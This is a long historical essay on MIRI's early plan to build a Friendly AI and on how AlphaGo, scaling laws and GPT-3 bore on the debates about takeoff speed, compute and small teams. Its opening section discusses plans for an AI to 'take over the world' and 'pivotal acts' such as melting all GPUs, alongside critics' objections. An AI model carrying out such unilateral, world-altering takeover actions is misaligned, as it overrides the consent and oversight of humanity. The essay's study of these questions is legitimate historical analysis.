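Wei Dai originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks" (risks to humanity's existence). After others objected, he changed this to building "a world-altering Friendly AI". One of the objectors, who posts as Habryka, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, they wanted to make technical progress, create a public field of research and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He acknowledged that MIRI might have leaned more toward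 building an AI during its four or five years of confidential work, which he understood less well.

Another participant, jessicata, recalled discussions at MIRI about "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to end the danger. One example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. She had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told the act had to be much bigger. She was not sure to what extent MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself. Habryka saw a huge difference between planning to carry one out and advising whoever was going to build a powerful AI anyway.

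The record from the early years supports Wei Dai's account. The Institute's first mission was to create a Friendly AI, and in February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build one. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's remark about the basement that October shows that he was open to another group building it. People's memories of the later years conflict. Wei Dai plausibly explains this by saying that different people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to take part in building something himself.

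### Was it a bad plan at the time?

MIRI gave up its plan mainly because the technical problem turned out to be so hard. Wei Dai argued that the plan would have been bad even if the problem had been easy. He thought MIRI would have built its own controversial philosophy into the AI, a small group would have held enormous power, and most of the world would have refused permission if asked. Above all, a small team working fast and in secret could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw. A careful enough team would therefore never launch the AI, so the plan was pointless unless the team was willing to launch recklessly.

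He had already made this last argument by 2012, when Karnofsky quoted his comparison with cryptography. One participant replied that he would want a team to go ahead if it really had a solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had found a decent way to settle who should govern. Wei Dai answered that thousands of researchers, working in public for years, still miss errors in cryptographic methods much simpler than an AI.

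Byrnes, who still holds much of the basement view, defended the plan, though he called his comment about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy and said he had not been around at the time. He agreed that the problems were serious but thought they were unavoidable. In his view, an international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN would also rely on dubious philosophy, miss hidden flaws and put a few people within reach of enormous power. He expected such a project to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse. Another commenter had understood the sales pitch to be that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. On that argument, listing the plan's faults is not enough to refute it.

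Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile use embryo selection or cloning to produce more geniuses, who could work on the problem as adults. Byrnes thought this would speed up dangerous AI as much as safety research, because most of today's geniuses don't work on safety. Yudkowsky had also considered human enhancement. In December 2002 he offered his ideas to anyone who would provide at least $100 million a year, but he thought humanity was too inattentive to support such projects while computers kept getting faster.

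Byrnes's defense depends on his view that superintelligence doesn't require much compute, "just ideas", so people can delay it a little but somebody will eventually build it. If that is right, a careful team with a bad plan may be the best available option. But if superintelligence needs enormous data centers, governments can find them and shut them down, and a long delay becomes a serious alternative. Much of the disagreement about MIRI's plan is therefore about whether the basement expectation was true.

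### DeepMind

Wei Dai also blamed the plan for predictably inspiring others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. His evidence concerns DeepMind. He cites an article according to which Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later provided an introduction to Thiel, an investor and one of the Institute's main donors, and Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Wei Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction and could not find any. By July 2012 Demis Hassabis, another founder, had raised several million dollars in venture capital, many times what Thiel had given the Institute in the year before the GiveWell interview.

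Byrnes thought that Wei Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI with his efforts to tell many people how important superintelligence would be. The talk and the introduction were part of those efforts, which Yudkowsky could have made without planning to build an AI himself. Byrnes saw a strong case, at least at first sight, that this publicity brought superintelligence closer, but it also helped to create the field of AI safety, and he had mixed feelings about the result. He doubted that the plan to build a Friendly AI had sped things up much. DeepMind had chosen a very different technical approach, so he guessed that Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI at all and had not founded DeepMind to beat it.

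Neither man could show what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Legg might have found the idea elsewhere, and DeepMind might have found another investor. But the comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, if Legg wrote it, fits Byrnes's guess. In that case, two years before he helped found DeepMind, Legg thought the Institute was going about things in the wrong order and would probably lose, and he was not worried that it would build AGI first.

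## What did AlphaGo change?

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Two years later a simpler version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and surpassed every human player within three days. The people who had argued about takeoff in 2008 and 2011 could now discuss a real jump in ability.

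### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²³. No computer can search all the sequences in either game. A program can reduce the search by considering fewer moves in each position, or by judging a position without playing the game out. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used a neural network for each.

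The first network, called the policy network, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from the games of strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The network then played about 1.28 million games against older versions of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins.

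The second, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first tried to train it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same winner, so the network memorized the games. The team then had the program play 30 million new games against itself and took one position from each.

A tree search combines the two. It runs through many imagined continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

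Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result the move has led to so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search begins with moves the policy network rates highly and gradually shifts to those that turn out well. At the end of each continuation, the value network evaluates the position, a fast but crude program plays out the rest of the game, and AlphaGo averages the two results. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

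AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one that had also played against itself. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did in its chess match against Kasparov. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. A single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

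### Dropping the human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. It used no human games or crude playouts. It had a single network, which proposed moves and judged positions, and which at first played at random.

For every move in a practice game, the network guided a search of 1,600 simulations. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to reduce an error of this form:

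error = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match those produced by the search, π. So the network learned to approximate the search's move probabilities without searching, and a better network made the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and came to play some new ones more often. But it was slow to learn "ladders", a kind of capture that human beginners learn early.

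DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The last row describes a second, larger AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained for 40 days.

| Version | Human games in training? | Hardware during play | Main result | Rating |
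|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

### Few people, but not little hardware

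The first paper has 20 authors and the second has 17, both within the "few dozen" people that the basement expectation allowed. But these researchers did not have to design chips or run data centers. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta. A team of the same size without such an owner would have had to get its computing power some other way.

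Training AlphaGo Zero took far more hardware than the four TPUs it needed to play a match, though this is easy to miss. A MIRI newsletter (2017), for example, described it as reaching superhuman performance "within three days, using 4 TPUs". If a game lasts about 150 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, the 4.9 million training games would take more than nine years to play one after another. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at once, while another 64 GPUs updated the network.

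The original AlphaGo took less computing power to train. Its three networks were trained on 50 GPUs for about three weeks, one day and one week, which would have taken a single GPU about four years. This excludes failed experiments and the computing needed to play the 30 million practice games. A small company might have been able to afford it, but it took far more computing power than the ordinary computer Yudkowsky had imagined in 2011 could provide.

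DeepMind kept the match with Fan Hui secret for about three months, until *Nature* published the method. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in public, but DeepMind did not explain how it had improved the program for that match until 19 months later. AlphaGo Master played its online games anonymously. Outsiders still had some warning, because DeepMind researchers had posted a paper in December 2014 on a network that chose Go moves, and a group in Edinburgh had independently built one. This looks more like the brief secrecy Hibbard predicted than like a project hidden from outsiders throughout.

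AlphaGo Zero's training resembled a seed AI in that each improvement helped produce the next. But training changed only the network's parameters. The search and the training procedure, both written by people, stayed the same. The result was close to what the commenter luzr had suggested in 2008, a fairly small program whose skill lay in a vast number of learned parameters. Access to its own source code would not obviously have helped it.

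### Yudkowsky and Hanson again

The claim about suddenness seemed to gain the most. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (20 October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that the result favored his side of the old debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero had discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected AI to need many specialized parts from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design.

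The speed impressed him too. In two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that hardly anyone bothered to test them against people. In the debate, he had relied mostly on self-improvement to explain why progress would be fast. He now wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

Silver and colleagues supply some evidence for his view of architecture. They trained four network designs on the same set of games, so none had more knowledge of Go to learn from than the others. Using a newer type of layer, taken from research on image recognition, added over 600 rating points. Merging the network that chose moves with the one that evaluated positions added about another 600.

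But AlphaGo Zero did need content, and got it by playing millions of games. This was possible because a short program can apply the rules of Go and work out the result of any move perfectly. Companies and biologists have no such simulator. Yudkowsky expected this objection and answered that people also have the complete rules of Go, yet took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. That is a good reason to think machines can learn very fast from the data they have, but they would still need a source of data in fields without a simulator.

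He also considered why nobody else could simply build an AlphaGo Zero. He thought that Google had chips others could not get, or DeepMind had unusual expertise in using published ideas, or both. A small team of brilliant programmers might match that expertise, but it would be stuck without the chips.

Hanson replied a day after the essay appeared. He doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, though he had never denied that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but doubted that it was the last tool needed, or close to the last.

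In his experience, people solved most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part was managing the complexity. Architecture mattered a great deal for a single tool but much less for a large system of many tools. He conceded that if a few simple tools were ever enough for nearly every job, the team that found the last one might "foom". He did not believe this, but agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

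Some readers thought Hanson was too dismissive. One pointed out that earlier game programs had relied on complicated collections of special rules, and that a simple tool had now replaced them and done better. Hanson answered that he counted this as going from N simple tools to N + 1.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) showed that the tool also worked on chess, where experts had spent decades refining the best programs by hand, and on shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Both are still games with exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. DeepMind (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. That was more ambitious than playing board games, but far from covering the whole economy.

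Hanson was right that mastery of Go is weak evidence of general ability. Yudkowsky had the stronger case on the narrower point, since many people would have expected a strong Go program to need a lot of human knowledge. One reader who leaned toward Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems had a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex. He thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but that a single case could not show it.

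### Had Go programs been on a steady trend?

Four years before the exchange, MIRI itself had published evidence for gradual progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that improvements mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Its evidence included the ratings of Go programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimated that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017, so crossing the human range took them more than thirty years. The early figures are partly informed guesses, because early programs rarely played in rated tournaments.

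AlphaGo's makers wrote that people had thought a program was "at least a decade away" from beating a professional. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the match with Lee Sedol began, argued that such claims relied on selectively chosen experts. In 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, about superhuman Go, and Bowling had said it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in about four years, which was only a year off. But progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and Brundage admitted that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise.

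The 2016 AlphaGo paper rated Crazy Stone, the best commercial Go program, at 1,929 points. It rated AlphaGo at 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many. Paul Christiano later estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo was about five years ahead of Crazy Stone on one machine and about six years ahead on many.

Christiano made this estimate while debating Yudkowsky in September 2021. He began by arguing that the jump was smaller than people thought, and put the later versions of AlphaGo about five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then rechecked the ratings and found that AlphaGo's successors were about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which meant sixteen years of normal progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate the gaps between top programs, he settled on a lead of roughly ten years,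 which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress and finds none. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. By the same standard, Christiano's final figure would just about make Go a break in the trend.

Christiano argued that few people had worked on Go programs before, and that DeepMind put in far more engineering than any earlier team, so it could make many years' worth of improvements at once. He expected such jumps to become rarer in technologies that attract a lot of money. The writer Gwern, whose comment appears in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, objected to treating the trend as an explanation. Programs that relied on tree search alone had stopped improving and still could not challenge human champions by 2021, so the trend would have flattened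 without a new method.

Both explanations seem partly right. Gwern's shows why a smooth curve was a poor guide to what would happen in Go. Christiano's gives a reason why Go might be a poor guide to AGI, if many rich companies are already working on AGI when it gets close.

### A jump from outside, steps from inside

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether there was also a sudden jump within DeepMind, and how good its second-best design was. It quotes an argument that AlphaGo contained very little new technology but "broke trends on Go performance".

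DeepMind's tests of partial versions of AlphaGo give some idea of how its progress may have looked from inside the company. On one machine, the policy network without any search rated 1,517, well below Crazy Stone. Search with the policy network and fast playouts, but no value network, reached 2,416. Adding the value network raised the rating to 2,890, and running AlphaGo on more machines raised it to 3,140. If the team had added the parts in that order, it would have seen several large steps, while everyone else first saw AlphaGo after the last one.

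The later versions look even steadier. The rating rose by 595 points in the five months between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and by 1,119 in the ten months after that. Both are between 110 and 120 points a month, about seven times the old trend. Among other changes for the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind trained the value network on AlphaGo's own games and repeated this several times, which it later described as a first step toward AlphaGo Zero. Progress inside the company was therefore very fast, but it did not all come from a single insight.

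For the basement expectation, it matters whether an advance is sudden for its developer or only for the public. A developer might have months of warning and weaker versions to test while the public has no warning. The developer could then learn from its mistakes, as Karnofsky had hoped, but governments and rival researchers could not. The Go case shows that this gap in warning can open even when a company publishes its work, and the gap would be wider if the company stopped publishing.

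### How far it moved people at MIRI

When DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky took it as a sign that there might be less time left before AGI, which he had not thought of Deep Blue or self-driving cars. In his 2017 essay, he added that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

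People around MIRI later disagreed about how much AlphaGo had surprised them. One, who was in the office that week, remembered no sense of being caught out. He recalled that staff had not predicted this exact event but had been telling everyone about this kind of thing. Another remembered that everyone in MIRI's circle was surprised to see it in the 2010s instead of the 2020s or 2030s, and blamed their lack of interest in neural networks. A third, who seems to have worked at MIRI, said the early date significantly changed the thinking of Yudkowsky and many of his colleagues, though other aspects of AlphaGo had matched their expectations.

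These memories are more compatible than they first seem. MIRI had expected sudden gains from simple methods, and saw one, but had not expected it so soon or from the neural networks that Yudkowsky had described in 2013 as having lost out. Yudkowsky later wrote that during the 2010s AI based on such networks had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

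## What did GPT-3 change?

Most subjects have no exact simulator like the one AlphaGo Zero learned from, but people have written a great deal about them. In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a neural network it had trained to predict text, most of it from the internet. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and add numbers, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. Training it also took far more hardware than a few programmers with ordinary computers would have.

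### Predicting the next word

A language model of this kind works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Because the text itself contains the right answers, nobody has to label it.

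Researchers measure the errors as a "loss", the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.30 means p was typically about 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and also varied the data and compute. The loss fell along smooth curves. For a network with enough data and training, it followed

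L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary. For 1.5 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. Doubling N to 3 billion multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, which gives 2.19. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 10% to about 11%.

Data and compute follow similar formulas, as long as nothing else holds the network back.

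| What grows | Exponent | Loss after one doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% of what it was | About 9,100-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | 94% | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 97% | About a million-fold |

The returns from scaling were small but predictable, and the curves showed no sign of flattening at the upper end. An engineer could train small models and use them to estimate how well a much larger one would predict text.

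The arrangement of a Transformer's layers made little difference compared with its size. With about the same number of parameters, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This fit poorly with the expectation that progress would come mainly from deep insights into the design of a mind. The Transformer itself did depend on an insight, but Google researchers had published it in 2017 for anyone to use.

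### What GPT-3 could do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested how far the trend would go. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. They filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes, added books and Wikipedia, and trained the network on 300 billion tokens.

A user could give GPT-3 a task by typing a few examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unfinished one. GPT-3 completed it by continuing the pattern. The model's parameters didn't change, so nothing it picked up from the examples carried over to the next user.

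With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test. The best earlier model that also answered from memory scored 60.5%, after special training on such questions. GPT-3 got 65.2% of a set of SAT analogy problems right, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. When people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with simple physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

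GPT-3 could have memorised some of its answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes like forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much it was learning new tasks from the prompt rather than recognising tasks from its training.

Gwern Branwen gave the best-known explanation of how text prediction could lead to such abilities in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. These early steps improve its predictions a lot, while later steps are much harder and improve them very little. For example, a network that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" for "Janelle" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses.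 Gwern argued that the remaining gap between a good model and a human reader consists mostly of these small, difficult improvements, including keeping track of who is dead and following an argument. On this account, a network that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually learn something like reasoning.

Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, whose results changed his mind. The argument shows what knowledge perfect prediction would require, but a real network might have needed more text than exists, or might have kept memorising facts forever.

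Hanson and Yudkowsky could each find some support for their views in those results. GPT-3 needed hundreds of billions of tokens of content, as Hanson might have expected. But most of that content came from the internet, and GPT-3 learned it with one general method, as Yudkowsky had suggested. Neither of them had said much about how much computation the learning would take.

### A million years on one processor

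For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For GPT-3 this gives

6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ parameters × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

In 2011 Yudkowsky had imagined the first working prototype on a two-gigahertz processor. At five operations per cycle, such a processor would perform ten billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 would take 3.14 × 10¹³ seconds, or about a million years, on one of these processors and about a thousand years on a thousand of them.

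OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of GPUs that Microsoft provided. After training, Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text. They wrote that even with this hardware, retraining was not feasible because of the cost, so they tried to measure how much the bug had affected the test results.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Newer models may well have used more, since companies often don't publish these figures.

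| Training run | Operations | Time at ten billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | About 1.6 × 10²³ | 500,000 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 million years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 billion years |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero is an OpenAI estimate that Gwern quotes. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero was already evidence against the hardware claim in 2017, though people could still think Go was a special case.

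Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and rightly stressed how cheap this was by the standards of governments or big science. The Singularity Institute had expected a Friendly AI project to cost roughly the same amount each year, so a small organisation with one generous donor could have paid for a run like GPT-3's. Such an organisation could not pay for the most expensive runs today. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023.

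Epoch AI converts operations into dollars like this:

cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

These estimates are for a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. As round figures, they assume that a company achieves 40% of this peak and pays $2 per chip-hour. A run the size of Grok 4's would then take 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips, and cost about $700 million. A run the size of GPT-3's would now cost about $440,000 on the same assumptions.

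A leading AI company needs compute for more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all the AI compute operating in the world for research, training and serving customers.

### People, capital and code

GPT-3 fit the old expectation of a small team quite well, and better than it fit the expectation of little hardware. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and its credits list seven people who built the large models and the training system, and four who ran the training experiments. Amodei designed and led the research. When he met Yudkowsky in 2013, he had imagined Google building such components.

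But the team relied on many other people. It thanked OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing staff, and the millions of people who had written the training text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that one participant compared training large models to work on particle accelerators, because it needs separate teams to run the experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and look for problems. This was one person's impression, but the work has not become simpler since 2021.

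OpenAI also needed money. Gwern thought this was why it had given up being a pure nonprofit and set up a company that could take investment. OpenAI lacked the Google funding that DeepMind had, so it made what he called a startup-like bet that scaling would work. He thought its richer rivals could have made the same bet but did not believe in scaling. OpenAI's lead therefore came partly from a few people who believed something most of their profession dismissed, much as Yudkowsky had expected. However, OpenAI published the evidence for this belief four months before GPT-3 and needed someone else's supercomputer to act on it.

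GPT-3 did not support the claim about self-rewriting. It did not design its successor or change its own code. People wrote the training procedure, which changed only the model's parameters. Feedback came instead through investors, because a good model attracted money to build a bigger one. Yudkowsky had foreseen this in 2002, but as a side effect rather than the main source of progress.

Yudkowsky had thought that an AI would improve smoothly only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate. The scaling laws do describe diminishing returns, but companies got steady progress by spending more and more on compute. If compute grows fivefold every year, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 8% a year. However, his argument was about an AI that does its own research, so GPT-3 neither confirmed nor refuted it.

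### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

An ability can improve abruptly even when the loss falls smoothly. Brown and colleagues trained the same model at eight sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the largest got 80%.

The loss had hardly moved in comparison. Gwern quotes the curve for these models as

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 13-billion-parameter model used 268 units, which gives a loss of about 1.97. The largest used 3,640, which gives 1.73. A 12% fall in the loss therefore went with an eightfold or greater rise in correct sums.

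Part of the explanation may be how people score such tests. Suppose an answer takes four steps and is wrong if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 55% of the time gets 9% of the answers right. At 95% per step, it gets 81%. The skill could therefore improve gradually while the score rose sharply. This is reassuring for a researcher who can measure the separate steps, but less so for someone who cares only whether the model can do the whole task.

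Gwern later drew a stronger conclusion from the jumps, suggesting that the smooth overall curve was an average of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which stalls for a while and then improves quickly. He argued that nobody outside information theory cares about the average, and he doubted that the easiest thing to measure was also the thing that mattered. He knew of no one who had predicted which abilities would appear in GPT-3, or who could do so for the next model.

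The abilities that impressed him came from an even smaller drop in loss than he thought. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number appears to be in bits and the second in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter.

GPT-3 therefore did not refute the claim that takeoff would be sudden. A company could now forecast its next model's loss fairly well, but it still had to train the model to find out what the model could do.

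### Would a cheaper method work?

The scaling laws describe one way of training one family of networks, and a different method might need far fewer resources. GPT-3 was trained on about 210 billion words, assuming 0.7 words per token. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would need about 19,000 years to take in that many. Brown and colleagues listed this inefficient use of text among the main limitations of their approach.

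The human brain thus shows that a mind can learn from far less text than GPT-3 did, but not that it can do so with less computation. In 2013 Yudkowsky used a crude estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a brain performs as many operations in one year as GPT-3's entire training required, and a twenty-year-old's brain has performed about twenty times as many. An ordinary computer in a basement was, by that estimate, far less powerful than a brain.

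Methods did improve soon afterward. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that companies had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern expected developers to respond by ending the race for more parameters and training models of the existing size more thoroughly. Even the people who discovered the scaling laws had been using compute inefficiently, which is some reason to think that other large gains in efficiency remain.

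Cheap hardware had also been enough for at least one major discovery. Most people date the rise of modern neural networks to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. A graduate student trained it on two gaming GPUs, in a computer that Gwern estimates cost about $1,500. A few people with a good idea could still make a discovery at home, but the later gains went to whoever could afford to train larger models.

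Nate Soares of MIRI continued to think that ideas might matter more than compute, a possibility that GPT-3's results do not rule out. He did not expect an AI to need as much computation as a brain to match its intelligence, and he saw a decent chance that new insights would play a big role, especially over fifty years.

### Who changed their minds

Gwern recalled two years later that the GPT-3 paper at first met with little attention and a good deal of scoffing at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on tests. By late October 2020 nobody had published a comparable model even a tenth the size. Opinion shifted once people could try GPT-3 themselves. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions, and Gwern complained that the researchers who had scoffed at the result were now calling it obvious.

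He had been a skeptic too. When he first took an interest in AI in 2004, the believers in scaling sounded to him like numerologists. In 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right."

Others thought the enthusiasts were going too far. The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would be useful and even wonderful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. That prediction has failed badly. Its case against relying on size alone looks stronger, since developers of later models added other kinds of training. Brown and colleagues had already suggested adding training from human feedback and by trial and error, because they thought pure prediction would probably hit limits.

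In September 2021, during an online chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an invited guest asked Yudkowsky how likely a hard takeoff was. He answered that, compared with his position in the debate with Hanson, reality had turned out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute.

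Since AlphaGo Zero he had accepted that fast gains might not need recursive self-improvement. He now conceded that he could also imagine people scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without it, so AI might stay at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before a foom. He was not sure that this would help anyone, and he still expected an AI well above human level in every respect to foom.

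In a comment later that month, he said he was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself into a superintelligence, but he did not want people to conclude that nothing could happen below that level. Deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had already moved faster than he expected, and he warned that reality might again be more extreme than what he was confident of.

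Some people thought Yudkowsky was being too generous to himself. One advocate of gradual progress thought GPT-3 was much closer to what they had expected than to what Yudkowsky had expected. Another critic, who had long favored neural networks, blamed "groupthink" at MIRI and on LessWrong. He thought people there had taken their ideas about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays instead of from the research, and that their mistake about networks undermined many of their conclusions about safety. He also argued that MIRI could not defend itself by saying it had only thought other methods were safer if those methods never had a chance of working.

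Gwern partly defended Yudkowsky. As Gwern understood it, Yudkowsky had always accepted that neural networks might work someday, and thought this would be bad because they would be unsafe. But he had doubted that this particular wave of research would get from early successes like AlphaGo to AGI. Gwern attributed his own better judgment to having followed the research more closely.

The record supports parts of both accounts. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and he expected an AGI to look more like DeepMind's game-playing programs. He may have meant that, once trained, GPT-3 could not use extra computing time to search for a better answer, as the game-playing programs could. But in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach would go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

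His claim about the debate with Hanson is fair on the points they argued about most. One simple design quickly learned many different tasks, which fits his expectations better than Hanson's economy of specialised tools. The claim looks weaker once Hibbard is included, since it was Hibbard who had expected enormous computers and wealthy owners.

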